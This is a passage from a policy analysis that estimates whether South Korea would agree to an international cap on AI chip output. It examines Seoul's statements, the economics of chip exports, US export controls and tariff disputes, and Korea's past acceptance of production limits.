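Most of these arguments are against Korea slowing down alone. A government could agree with them and still accept a limit that applied to everyone, which is how the first section defined a willing government. No senior Korean official appears to have said publicly what Seoul would do if the United States, China and the other major developers all slowed down.

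President Lee Jae-myung does not appear to have proposed a joint slowdown at either of two suitable international meetings. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, he promoted AI as a way to solve international problems and set out a plan to make Korea a global AI hub, according to 최 (2026), in *李대통령, UN총회서 '건설적 기여국 연대' 제안…“글로벌 AI허브 조성*. In a written address on 22 October, he described AI as an all-out global contest between nations, as the journalist 문장원 reported. In November, at the Shenzhen summit of APEC, a Pacific economic forum that includes both the United States and China, he emphasized shared growth through AI and an Asia-Pacific AI center.

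The government's silence is easy to explain, since Washington had already rejected the idea and Korea had little to gain by reviving it. Bae's post is more informative because he distinguished between a leader that slows and a follower that slows, rather than saying that Korea would not slow down unless the leaders did. His distinction would still apply if both leading powers agreed to a slowdown. On that reading, Seoul might welcome restraint by the United States and China but ask for time to catch up before accepting any itself. Kim Sung-hun proposed something similar at the seminar, although he was speaking for industry.

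Whether latecomers would need an exemption depends on how the slowdown worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading developer uses 50 times as much training compute as a Korean one. If an agreement let developers at most double their compute each year, and all of them did, the leader would still be 50 times ahead after ten years. If the agreement instead capped compute at the leader's present level, a Korean developer that tripled its compute every year would catch up in less than four years. Seoul would have good reason to resist the first agreement and like the second. Amodei's proposal could resemble either one, depending on whether its standards covered every developer or only those at the front.

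The latecomer argument would not work against a cap on chip output, because Korea leads in memory chips and, by Bae's own distinction, a leader is in a better position to slow down. But his underlying concern was national competitiveness, which would apply at least as strongly to an industry in which Korea is ahead. Seoul could object to a cap on that ground instead. According to the journalist 박지원, Lee declared in San Francisco in July that Korea would use its memory industry to become a trustworthy "AI chip production base" and an irreplaceable part of the AI supply chain. Chips are also one of the three "mega-projects" that his government announced in June, along with data centers and physical AI (robots and other machines that AI controls).

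Seoul's statements that autumn are therefore weak evidence that it would reject such a cap. A government that would accept a binding limit on everyone could still refuse to slow down alone, but it would have had more reason to mention a possible joint agreement. If a willing government would have responded as Seoul did 70% of the time, and an unwilling one 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 0.74, and an estimated 10% chance that Seoul is willing would fall to about 7.6%.

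## What would a cap on AI chip output cost Korea?

A cap on AI chip output could cost South Korea a great deal or make it richer, depending on which chips it covers. A worldwide limit on memory production would raise memory prices, and Korean firms would receive much of the gain. If governments limited finished accelerators instead, Korean firms would lose orders while companies elsewhere benefited from the higher prices.

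The size of Korea's stake affects the starting odds in the first section's formula, because a country with a lot to lose from a cap is less likely to accept one, even if it has hosted AI summits. Seoul didn't choose the size of that stake to show anything, so it isn't a signal.

### How much of the export boom is price

South Korea exported $62.98 billion of chips in November 2026, 51.8% of its total exports of $121.64 billion (박 2026, *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*). Chip exports were up 264.9% from a year earlier. Memory accounted for $56.96 billion of them, about 90% (손 2026, *반도체 수출 5000억弗 눈앞…내년 호황의 복병은 '가격'*).

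Korean factories did not ship anything like 265% more chips. October is the best month for separating price from volume, because both kinds of data exist for it. Chip exports that month rose 259% in value, to $56.4 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $115.3 bil. in Oct. on strong chip sales* (2026). The volume of computer, electronic and optical exports, a category that includes memory chips, rose 51.2%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's export volume surges at record pace in October* (2026). Dividing one by the other gives the change in price:

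3.59 ÷ 1.512 ≈ 2.37

The average price rose by roughly 137%. October's chips would have earned about $24 billion at the previous year's prices. Higher prices added the other $33 billion, about four fifths of the year's increase.

This is a rough estimate because the volume category also includes goods such as computers. If chip shipments grew faster than the rest of the category, the price effect was smaller than estimated. But the method works well for exports as a whole, where it gives a price rise of 44%. That is close to the 45.5% rise in the Bank of Korea's contract-currency export price index, which 홍 (2026) reported in *10월 수출물가 상승 전환⋯환율·유가 하락에 수입물가 ↓*.

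Prices can also fall quickly. The contract price of a standard DDR5 memory chip rose 161.6% in the year to November, but only 2% in November. The price of NAND flash, the memory used for storage, fell 8% that month. 손 reports that forecasters cited by the Bank of Korea think ordinary memory prices could start falling in the first half of 2027, while HBM prices keep rising. November's exports are therefore a high baseline for estimating a cap's cost, since any cap would probably take effect in a weaker market.

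### How much of it depends on AI

The headline export figures don't show what share of the chips ends up in AI data centers, but we can put rough bounds on it.

Bernstein estimates that Samsung and SK hynix together sold $16.3 billion of HBM for accelerators in the third quarter, or $5.4 billion a month. That is around a tenth of Korea's recent chip exports.

Data centers also buy ordinary memory for servers and flash for storage. If they bought between half and two thirds of Korea's other memory exports, which is only a guess, AI and data centers would account for about 50% to 63% of all chip exports. That would be between a quarter and a third of everything South Korea sells abroad. These shares exclude storage drives for data centers, which the trade ministry counts as computers. Computer exports rose 410% in the year to November, to $7.13 billion.

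AI also raises the price of memory used outside data centers, because chipmakers have shifted production toward HBM, leaving less ordinary memory for phones and PCs. By the broadest measure of its effect, AI accounts for most of the $46 billion rise in monthly chip exports since November 2025, and that rise is 73% of the current monthly total. A cap on accelerators would directly affect only about a tenth of Korea's chip exports, but it could reverse much of the price rise in the rest.

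American companies are behind most of this demand, even where the trade figures list another destination. Between 2023 and the year to June 2026, Taiwan's share of Korea's AI-related exports rose from 8% to 14.8% and the American share rose from 9.8% to 15.8%, while China's fell from 33.3% to 26.8%. The Bank of Korea found that much of the HBM shipped to Taiwan goes on to the United States (Im 2026, *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens*). SK hynix's two main Korean sites sent half of their memory exports to Taiwan over the past year, but the company earned 69% of its 2025 revenue in the United States.

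Staying out of an agreement would therefore not protect South Korea from its effects. If the United States limited how many accelerators American companies could install, SK hynix would still lose orders.

### Growth and tax revenue

The Bank of Korea expects the economy to grow by 3.9% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027. In November it raised its 2027 forecast from 2.9%, its largest upward revision to a next-year forecast since it began making them in 2008 (Lee, 2026, *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*). Computers, electronics and optical devices, including chips, made up 20.7% of nominal GDP in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 7.5% from 2022 to 2025 (이, 2026, *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'*).

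Some private forecasters are less optimistic. Nomura expects growth of 2.9% in 2027 and Barclays 3.4%, partly because they doubt how far the chip boom will spread to the rest of the economy, according to Lee (2026), in *Global banks split on Korea's 2027 growth outlook*.

The central bank has not estimated the effect of an output cap, but it has modeled something similar. In its downside scenario, AI investment is delayed, financing becomes harder and Chinese firms supply more memory, all at once. 홍 (2026), in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러*, gives the results:

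| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory prices compared with the main forecast | 15% lower | 51% lower |
| Growth in the main forecast | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Growth in the downside scenario | 3.4% | 2.1% |

Together, the two years of slower growth would leave the economy about 1.5% smaller at the end of 2028 than in the main forecast. That would be a serious loss but not a collapse, and exports would still be around $900 billion in 2028. The bank had earlier estimated that a marked slowdown in AI investment by big technology companies would by itself cut 2027 growth by 0.4 percentage points, according to 임 and 이 (2026) in *성장률 3.3%로 끌어올린 반도체…한은 "내년 상반기까지 호황"*.

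Both estimates understate the damage to incomes, because real GDP measures output at constant prices. If a country shipped the same number of chips for half the money, its real GDP would barely change, but its companies would earn less and its government would collect less tax.

South Korea's tax revenue depends heavily on chip profits. The finance ministry expects record tax revenue of 478.6 trillion won (about $353 billion) in 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). It puts the combined operating profit of Samsung and SK hynix at 638 trillion won, seven times the 2025 figure. For 2027, it forecasts 216.7 trillion won from corporate tax and 180 trillion from income tax, according to Park (2026), *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*.

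However, corporate tax revenue lags behind profits. The two firms paid 11.2 trillion won in the first half of 2026, mostly on their 2025 profits, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 상반기 법인세 11.2조…역대 두번째*. If the government agreed to a cap, the full loss of tax revenue would therefore take some time to reach its budget.

The Bank of Korea estimates that the chip boom will create 576 trillion won of extra value added. The government will get 31% of it, companies 57% and households 7%, according to 홍 (2026), *역대급 반도체 호황이 만든 576조원⋯기업 '쏠림'·가계 '찔끔'*. The government's share is about 179 trillion won, 38 times what it plans to invest in the frontier AI project. So the government, whose officials would negotiate a cap, is one of the boom's main beneficiaries.

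### If the cap covers memory

Suppose an agreement made every memory producer cut output by 20%. Buyers would compete for what was left and the price would rise. How far it rose would depend on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price goes up by 1%. If elasticity is the same at every price, then

new revenue ÷ old revenue = (new output ÷ old output)^(1 − 1/elasticity)

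With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, and 0.8 to the power of −1 is 1.25, so revenue rises by 25%. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 0.5 and revenue falls by about 11%. The last column applies the formula to Korea's November memory exports of $57.0 billion.

| Elasticity | Price | Revenue | Monthly memory exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 56% | up 25% | $71.2 billion |
| 1 | up 25% | unchanged | $57.0 billion |
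| 2 | up 12% | down 11% | $50.9 billion |

Profits would not fall much in most of these cases because costs are a small part of sales. At SK hynix's 80% margin, operating profit would fall by only about 13% even if the elasticity were 2 and making fewer chips saved nothing.

Memory prices and volumes both rose over the past year, which means that demand itself was growing, so the figures don't show the elasticity, or how buyers would have responded to higher prices alone. The behavior of AI companies suggests that it is low for now. The nine largest technology companies are on course to spend $957 billion on AI investment in 2026, up from $465 billion in 2025, according to 권 (2026) in *수출 42.7%가 반도체…AI가 끌고 가격이 밀었다*. A company investing that much will pay a lot to avoid leaving accelerators idle for lack of memory. Phone and PC makers are less able to pay higher prices, and the Bank of Korea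 thinks they may cut their orders. Over several years, AI developers would also find ways to use less memory. A memory cap would therefore probably raise Korean revenue at first, but the gain would shrink over time.

The result is very different if only South Korea cuts output. Suppose Korean firms have two thirds of the market, as they do in DRAM, the price elasticity of world demand is 0.5, and rival producers raise output by 1% for every 1% increase in price. If the Korean firms alone cut output by 20%, the price rises by about 17%, Korean revenue falls by 6%, and rivals' revenue rises by 37%. If Micron and CXMT faced the same limit, Korean revenue would instead rise by a quarter.

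Governments could also take the gain away from the chipmakers by auctioning the right to produce, or buyer countries might insist on price controls. A Korean negotiator would want production quotas to be free and based on past output. Such quotas would also protect Samsung and SK hynix from CXMT's growth, so China would have a reason to object.

### If the cap covers finished accelerators

A 20% cut in accelerator output would reduce HBM orders by about 20% if each accelerator kept the same amount of memory. Based on Bernstein's third-quarter figures, the two Korean firms would lose about $1.1 billion a month in orders, less than 2% of November's chip exports.

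The price of HBM would also tend to fall, because SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would be competing for fewer orders with production lines idle. If it fell by 25%, the lower price and the lost sales together would cut HBM revenue by 40%.

Accelerators, meanwhile, would become more expensive. With an elasticity of 0.5, their price would rise by 56% and their sellers' revenue by 25%. The gain would go to the companies that controlled the supply of accelerators, such as Nvidia, which designs most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC. Cloud companies that already owned many accelerators could charge customers more to use them. The memory makers would have little bargaining power, because HBM would no longer be scarce.

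The larger loss would come from ordinary memory. Chipmakers could switch idle HBM lines back to ordinary DRAM, and data centers with fewer accelerators would need fewer servers and storage drives. Both changes would push prices down. Korea exported roughly $51.5 billion of memory other than HBM in November. If its price fell by 15%, as memory prices do in the first year of the central bank's downside scenario, exports would drop by $7.7 billion a month, seven times the direct loss on HBM.

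Cheaper memory would help other Korean manufacturers, but the gain would be small compared with what chipmakers earn. Samsung's mobile and network business lost 600 billion won in the third quarter and its television and appliance business lost 200 billion, as memory became more expensive. Its chip division made 106.5 trillion won in the same quarter.

A cap could cost Korea less if it limited the number of accelerators, because companies would try to get more out of each one, for example by adding more memory. With 20% fewer accelerators and 25% more HBM in each, total HBM demand would stay the same. The incentive to add memory would be weaker if the agreement limited total computing capacity instead, and a limit based on memory bandwidth would directly discourage extra HBM.

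### The version nobody has proposed

The same 20% cut can therefore raise South Korea's chip income by a quarter or reduce it, depending on where governments apply the cut. Both detailed proposals with production caps apply them to processors, which would reduce South Korea's income.

A cap on HBM would limit accelerators too and leave the memory makers in control of the scarce product, which makes it look like an attractive compromise, but the sums involved are small next to ordinary memory. A 25% increase in HBM revenue would be worth about $1.4 billion a month to the Korean firms. If they moved the unused lines to ordinary DRAM and its price fell by 3%, the price drop would cancel that gain unless the extra DRAM sales made up for it.

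Only a limit on all memory would clearly favor Korea, and governments would struggle to justify one on safety grounds because it would make every phone, car and laptop more expensive. Seoul would do better to ask for compensation. Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan, for example, would give South Korea a share of permitted processor output. If countries could trade their shares, South Korea could sell what its factories didn't use. The income would depend on the size of its share, which would be small if governments based it on past production.

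### Costs outside the formula

The formula compares two levels of output, but the industry is expanding. The Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, a state research body, expects chip exports to grow from $515 billion in 2026 to $669 billion in 2027, with volume rising as well as value. A cap set at the 2026 level would not reduce present output, but it would prevent much of that growth.

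A cap would also remove the reason for building new factories. The Bank of Korea's 2027 forecast relies on investment in HBM capacity, chip plants and data centers, and the IT sector accounts for 46% of equipment investment in manufacturing. Construction would stop well before exports fell. An industry source told 권 that new capacity will arrive in volume at the end of 2027 or early in 2028 at the earliest. A cap agreed before then would cancel planned factories, whereas a later one would leave finished factories idle while chipmakers still had to pay for them. If the new factories produced a glut, however, a later cap on memory would help chipmakers by holding up prices, much as a cartel does.

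A cap would put few jobs at risk relative to the value of the exports affected. Samsung and SK hynix's combined sales were 3.2 times as high in the first half of 2026 as three years earlier, but their staff grew by only 6%, to 165,000, according to *반도체 '집중형 호황'⋯삼전닉스 매출 3배 뛸 때 고용 6% 늘었다* (홍, 2026). Each billion won of AI-related exports supports about 1.5 jobs at suppliers, compared with 4.3 for car exports. Workers at the two firms have far more to lose in pay. The Bank of Korea estimates their 2026 bonuses at 570 million won each at SK hynix and 510 million in Samsung's chip division, or around $400,000. A cap that lowered chip profits would badly hurt a fairly small group of people who work for the country's two most important companies.

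The most lasting harm could be that Korean firms lose ground to competitors. The Bank of Korea notes that Chinese firms are entering the memory market because prices have kept rising even as supply grows. A cap that kept prices high would encourage them further unless it also applied to them. A cap on accelerators would instead reduce income from HBM, the product in which Korean firms are furthest ahead of China, and that income helps pay for the next generation of chips. Kim Tae-gon, an engineering professor at Korea University, pointed out to 권 that the United States once had several memory makers and now has only Micron. If the Korean firms fell behind during a cap, they might not recover after it ended.

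South Korea would also get less computing power for its own AI plans. If a 20% cut in accelerators raised their price by 56%, the frontier AI project's GPU budget would buy 6,400 Vera Rubins instead of 10,000. On the cautious estimate given earlier, the time needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from seven months to about eleven. Buying all 10,000 would cost another 2.2 trillion won, which the government could afford, since it is less than 1% of this year's expected profits at Samsung and SK hynix. Getting the GPUs might be harder than paying for them. Nvidia would have fewer to sell and would have to decide whether to supply a new Korean company before American customers that buy far more, and the US government might want to influence that decision.

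## How has Seoul responded to outside limits on its chips?

South Korea has tolerated American limits on where its chipmakers may sell and expand, but it has never accepted a limit on their total chip output. Washington could enforce most of the sales and expansion limits without Seoul's consent, because Korean memory plants depend on American equipment and software. When the United States complained in November 2026 about how much chip capacity Korea was building, Seoul said it would keep building.

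### HBM sales to China

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, began to require a license for sales of HBM to China, which it would normally refuse. The rule covers memory stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Bandwidth density is the speed at which a stack moves data, divided by the area it covers. Samsung's HBM2E, an older product that Chinese companies were still buying, moved about 410 gigabytes per second and covered about 110 square millimeters:

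410 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.7

That is nearly twice the limit, and newer generations exceed it by more. The rule covers HBM from Korean factories because BIS claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

The Korean trade ministry said the rule would have a limited effect on Korean companies, and the companies complied. Samsung had more to lose than SK hynix, which sold most of its HBM to Nvidia. But AI companies outside China wanted more HBM than the industry could make, so the rule mostly changed who bought Korean memory and had little effect on factory output.

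Seoul was also in no position to bargain, because President Yoon declared martial law the day after BIS announced the rule and the country had no settled government for the next six months. Its quiet compliance is therefore poor evidence of what it would accept in calmer times.

Korea does not appear to have written its own export controls on HBM, but it has matched US controls when it stood to lose little. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States restricted foreign goods bound for Russia but exempted allies with similar controls. Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, so it tightened its own export rules and won an exemption within about a week. Russia bought few Korean chips. China, including Hong Kong, has taken around 60% of Korea's chip exports over the past decade, according to *Annual Consultation Report Korea 2025* (Koh, 2026), a study for a regional economic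 monitoring body.

### A freeze on the Chinese factories

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. Koh estimates that plants in China account for 30% to 40% of each company's global output. They need American equipment, which BIS began to restrict in October 2022. Seoul has been asking for exceptions ever since:

- In October 2022, BIS gave both companies a one-year exemption.
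- In October 2023, it made the exemption indefinite by adding the plants to a list of "validated end users", which could receive equipment without individual licenses. Companies on the list had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials.
- In August 2025, BIS withdrew that status from the end of the year. It said it would license equipment to keep the existing plants running, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology.
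- The companies then received clearance to bring equipment into China during 2026, as the regulatory news site Regfollower (2026) reported. They will need another clearance for 2027.

The 2025 policy is the closest thing to an output cap that Korean chipmakers have faced. It limits the number of wafers their Chinese plants can process. A freeze on technology also holds down production, because memory makers can also raise output by fitting more data onto each wafer.

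But the policy applies only to factories in China. Suppose a company makes a third of its memory there and the rest in Korea. If it doubles its Korean capacity while its Chinese capacity stays the same, its total output rises by two thirds. Seoul can tolerate this kind of limit because companies can expand in Korea instead, which creates jobs and tax revenue there. Under a worldwide cap on output, companies couldn't make up for the lost growth by expanding elsewhere.

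Samsung and SK hynix also accepted a similar limit in return for money. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 offers subsidies for factories in the United States, but for ten years a recipient may not expand an advanced chip plant in China by more than 5%. The Korean government asked Washington in 2023 to loosen this condition, but Washington kept the 5% limit. The companies took the subsidies anyway, and in December 2024 Samsung was awarded up to $4.7 billion and SK hynix up to $458 million. The contracts were signed by the companies rather than the Korean government, and the limit again covered only plants in China, but the companies did agree to restrict capacity for compensation.

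SK hynix offered Washington a more ambitious bargain, new capacity in America in exchange for more capacity in China, but did not get the licenses. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in Marcy, New York, and SK hynix wanted higher sales from Dalian to help pay for them. That required more American equipment in Dalian, which the Commerce Department was reluctant to approve because it could expand or upgrade the Chinese plant, as James Jungbok Lee explains. Solidigm has now dropped the New York plan, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, but SK hynix told Jie (2026), in *Trump’s 300% tariff threat piles pressure on Samsung, SK hynix*, that it had finalized nothing.

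### The packaging rule of November 2026

Under the latest American limit, BIS presumes that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer process or better is an advanced AI chip, which needs an export license. A manufacturer can rebut this presumption in several ways, such as by having a packaging and testing firm approved by Washington confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Of the 24 approved firms worldwide, six are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco.

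An interim rule published in November closes this route to many customers, as the journalist 이형두 reported. The rule excludes chip designers that are based in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or that have parent companies there. It also excludes designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Previously, a small Malaysian company could have had Samsung make its 20-billion-transistor chip and Nepes package and check it. Now the designer needs Washington's approval first, or the manufacturer needs a license.

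BIS wants its November rule to stop Chinese companies from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting their AI chip orders into amounts small enough to escape the license requirement. The rule followed reports about the possible diversion of Nvidia processors to China. Eight days before the rule, Jo (2026) warned in *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for Korean chipmakers* that the affair could bring stricter compliance checks for HBM suppliers, but the rule does not address HBM.

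Samsung's contract chip business and the packaging firms may lose some orders. Seoul does not appear to have publicly asked for an exemption or adopted a matching rule, and the companies have little choice but to comply. A government that would never accept an output cap would behave the same way, since little money is at stake and a fight with Washington could put much more at risk.

### What Washington asked for in November

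The other American complaint was about quantity. On 25 November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies had policies that contributed to "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing and burdened American commerce. South Korea was one of them, along with China, Japan, Taiwan and the European Union.

The finding allows tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The Trump administration needed a new legal basis for tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down its previous ones in February, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). The charge of excess capacity was therefore useful to the administration whether or not officials were worried about Korean memory chips.

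USTR gave chips as a leading example. *美, '과잉생산' 원인으로 韓 반도체·車 육성 정책 지목* (정, 2026) reported that USTR objected to Korea's target of $200 billion in chip exports by 2030 and to the tax breaks, electricity and water the state provides to meet it. At November's rate, Korea exports that much in less than four months. USTR also pointed out that two Korean companies hold more than 70% of the world DRAM market and 51% of the flash memory market.

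The proposed penalty is mild relative to the accusation. Most Korean goods would face a total tariff of up to 15%, the ceiling the two governments agreed on in 2025. For the many goods already taxed at 12.5% after an earlier investigation into forced labor, the increase would be at most 2.5 percentage points. The rate could rise to 25% if talks fail or Korea does not keep its commitments. USTR will take written comments until 5 January 2027 and start public hearings on 25 January.

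The tariff would not apply to chips. According to 정 (2026), in *美, 과잉생산 관세...한국 15% 상한 유지 25% 인상 가능성 열어둬*, the proposal excludes goods covered by Section 232, a separate law on imports and national security, and these include semiconductors. If Washington used the tariff to respond to a Korean chip policy it disliked, the tariff would fall on other Korean exporters.

The proposal, as reported, contains no ceiling on Korean output and no request for one. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, complained about governments that add supply without adding demand. Seoul could meet that complaint by ending its tax breaks and making the chipmakers pay for their own power lines, but output would stay the same if the companies built the same factories anyway.

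Washington has been much more specific about where chips should be made. *When the chips are down* (Teo, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told memory makers to build in America or pay a 100% tariff. In July he called on Samsung and SK hynix by name to build memory plants there. In December, after attending the groundbreaking for a TSMC plant in Arizona, President Trump threatened companies that do not build factories in America with tariffs of 100%, 200% or 300%, depending on the industry.

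These threats seem inconsistent with wanting fewer chips in the world. If Samsung built its next DRAM plant in Texas instead of Korea, the world would have the same number of plants. In *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026), Lee Jong-hwan, an engineering professor at Sangmyung University, says the criticism partly reflects Washington's desire for more chip investment in the United States.

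American officials may want a share of the profits too. At a meeting in June, a deputy trade representative told Korea's trade minister that America deserved part of the two companies' gains because American customers had bought so many of their chips, according to an industry source quoted in *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'* (Lee, 2026). A senior Korean official confirmed the claim, but the trade ministry said it knew nothing about it.

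The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how Seoul would respond to an output cap. A safety agreement would have to limit output at Micron's American plants as well as the Korean ones, whereas Washington's present demands would help American production grow.

### Seoul's defense of its chip clusters

South Korea rejected the accusation at every stage. In April, the trade ministry denied in writing that Korea had structural excess capacity, The Korea Times reported. At a hearing in Washington in May, officials stressed market principles and restructuring led by private companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Attends USTR 'Section 301' Hearing, Emphasizes 'Market Principles'*. After the finding in November, the ministry said that demand and companies' decisions drive investment, and that it was not considering major changes to industrial policy. It aimed to keep the 15%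 ceiling. On 1 December, officials and companies met to plan a response, according to The Korea Herald's *Govt, industry discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity* (2026).

The main project in dispute is a new chip cluster around Gwangju, in the southwest. Samsung and SK hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $299 billion) and would together build four plants there. The government is to provide infrastructure and plans to use land at Gwangju Air Base once the military has moved out. The cluster is part of a national plan to double DRAM capacity in five years (The Business Times, *South Korea unveils ambitious tech plan*, June 2026).

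President Lee Jae-myung has tried to speed up large chip projects. In July he told officials to start compulsory purchase while they were still negotiating with landowners, rather than leaving it until last as usual, and to secure electricity and water before companies need them. He noted that an earlier cluster, at Yongin near Seoul, had taken six years from site selection to groundbreaking, as iFeng's *李在明：要千方百计加速推进大型芯片项目* (2026) reported. On 23 September, eleven days after Amodei called for slower AI development, Lee told investors in New York that Korea would double its semiconductor production capacity within five years. The Korea Times' *Lee pledges to double chip output in 5 yrs* (2026) reported that he also asked for American investment.

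Lee answered USTR on 29 November. He told reporters that competition had become a contest among nations, in which a company's success depends on how well its government performs. "We're past the point where we can simply leave things to companies," he said, according to Yi (2026), in *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*.

Lee's account conflicts with that of his own trade ministry, which had spent eight months arguing that companies and markets make the decisions. His version seems closer to the truth, at least for the Gwangju cluster. A government that supplies the land, power and water for a chip plant can easily stop or delay the next one by withholding them, so Seoul would not need new powers to enforce a cap on capacity.

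Lee also argued that the world has too few chips, not too many, and that rising prices prove it (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*). He is right about the present market. When USTR opened its investigation in March, its notice described the signs of excess capacity as large or persistent trade surpluses, or underused factories (USTR, 2026). Korea has the surplus, but its memory plants are far from idle.

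USTR's worry about the future is more reasonable. Plants started now will open in several years, when the market may be weaker, and memory makers have often overbuilt during booms. Lee's argument about shortages would no longer be convincing once prices fell.

The plan to double capacity is some evidence that Korea would not accept a cap, since a government that wanted to keep an agreement within reach might avoid committing to hundreds of billions of dollars of new factories. But no agreement exists, and even a willing government might build first to get a bigger quota if negotiators based national quotas on past output. If a willing government would have made such a plan 60% of the time and an unwilling one 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.67, and a 10% estimate that Seoul is willing would fall to about 7%. This evidence partly duplicates Seoul's September rejection of a slowdown,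 since both came from the same concern with national competitiveness.

### When chipmakers cut output themselves

Korean memory makers have reduced production in the past, most recently during the slump that began in 2022. Phone and PC makers had bought too much memory during the pandemic, and prices collapsed when they stopped buying. SK hynix and Micron announced cuts in late 2022. Samsung waited until April 2023, when its quarterly operating profit had fallen by about 96%, to say it would lower memory output to a "meaningful" degree, without giving a number. Its chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won that year and returned to profit in the first quarter of 2024.

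Those cuts made commercial sense because the last chips produced were selling for less than they cost to make. A treaty limit would matter most when each additional chip earns a large profit. A company that cuts in a slump can also reverse its decision the next month, and in 2023 the companies planned to reverse theirs. They cut mainly older products and kept developing HBM, and Samsung continued to invest in new plants, but an agreement on AI would have to restrict the most advanced chips first.

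Each memory maker gains most when its rivals cut output and it does not, so some will wait, as Samsung did. The companies cannot legally solve this by agreeing on output among themselves. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) paid US fines of $300 million and $185 million for fixing DRAM prices with competitors. A treaty could impose the same cut on all the memory makers at once and make it legal.

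Verification would be harder under a treaty. Samsung did not have to tell outsiders how large its "meaningful" production cut was in 2023, but other governments would want inspectors to count the wafers.

The Korean government has organized capacity cuts in another industry. In August 2025, ten petrochemical companies agreed with the government to close up to 3.7 million tons of naphtha-cracking capacity, about a quarter of the national total. (Naphtha crackers turn a product of crude oil into the raw materials for plastics.) Financial News (2026) reported that USTR later used this against Seoul, saying the government had acknowledged the need to reduce petrochemical capacity.

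The petrochemical cuts are the best evidence that Seoul can accept lower output and get powerful companies to go along with it. But the government was helping those companies give up plants, many of which Chinese competition had already made unprofitable. Memory, by contrast, is very profitable, and SK hynix has an 80% margin. If Seoul ever accepts a cap on memory output, it will probably be during a glut, when prices are falling and the Gwangju plants are half built.

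### What Korea got in return

Korea got different things in return for the limits it accepted. It got nothing obvious for the HBM control. On Russia, an exemption let it keep control of its own export licensing. For the limits on their plants in China, Korean chipmakers got permission to keep those plants running and CHIPS Act subsidies for new ones in America.

Seoul has once accepted a numerical limit, on its steel exports to the United States. In 2018 it agreed to hold them to 70% of their recent average in exchange for an exemption from a 25% US tariff. The deal did not limit how much steel Korean mills could make or sell elsewhere.

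In the 2025 trade deal, Seoul promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and in return Washington lowered its tariff on Korean goods from 25% to 15%. Washington also promised to treat Korea no worse than its competitors on chip tariffs. The Korea Times' *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged* (2026) reported that Korea's industry minister was still relying on that promise in September. A government willing to accept a cap on chip output would also demand equal treatment with its rivals first, but Seoul's request for equal treatment on tariffs does not show that it would accept a cap on the same terms.

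American promises have not held up well. The "indefinite" exemption for the Chinese plants lasted about two years. Trump ended the steel exemption in March 2025 and reimposed the 25% tariff. The 15% ceiling was barely a year old when USTR raised the possibility of 25%. A Korean negotiator who remembered these cases would hesitate to give up chip output, which is hard to win back from competitors, in exchange for tariff relief or equipment licenses that a later American president could cancel. Getting the benefits in advance would be safer, and so would a clause that released Korea from the cap if the other side stopped providing them.

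## Does accepting a threshold for models predict consent to a cap on chips?

South Korea's compute threshold is weak evidence that it would accept a cap on chip output. Its nuclear and missile history is a better guide, because in those cases Seoul gave up technology it wanted, usually under heavy outside pressure and for something in return. It has since got out of one of those limits and is trying to loosen another.

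### The case for yes

South Korea has partly accepted that more computing power makes AI more dangerous, because Article 32 of its AI Basic Act uses training compute to help decide which developers must manage severe risks. Some opponents of hardware limits deny this link, but Korean negotiators would find it hard to do so. They could still argue about where to set a limit on chips.

South Korea also has its own experts, at MSIT and the AI Safety Institute. If other governments proposed a cap, Seoul could ask these experts whether the danger was real, without relying on Washington or Samsung.

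If most of the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration later backed a chip cap on safety grounds, blocking it would also hurt South Korea's reputation.

International limits can also develop from milder rules. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with tracking chips and leaves the production cap as a later option. A country that already collects safety reports from developers above a compute threshold has some practice at the first stage.

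### The case for no

The threshold places light duties on AI developers, for now mainly American ones, and doesn't limit chip production. A cap on accelerators would cost SK hynix and Samsung money from the start. Seoul's acceptance of the threshold therefore doesn't show that it would restrict its own most profitable companies.

The government can also change the threshold by decree, but other countries would want a production cap that a later Korean government could not drop so easily.

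The Act is also largely industrial policy, meant to make South Korea a leading AI power. Making and buying more chips serves the same goal, so the motive behind the law would be a reason to oppose a cap. MSIT drafted the threshold, but chips belong to the trade ministry, which has spent most of 2026 defending Korea's chip capacity against American complaints.

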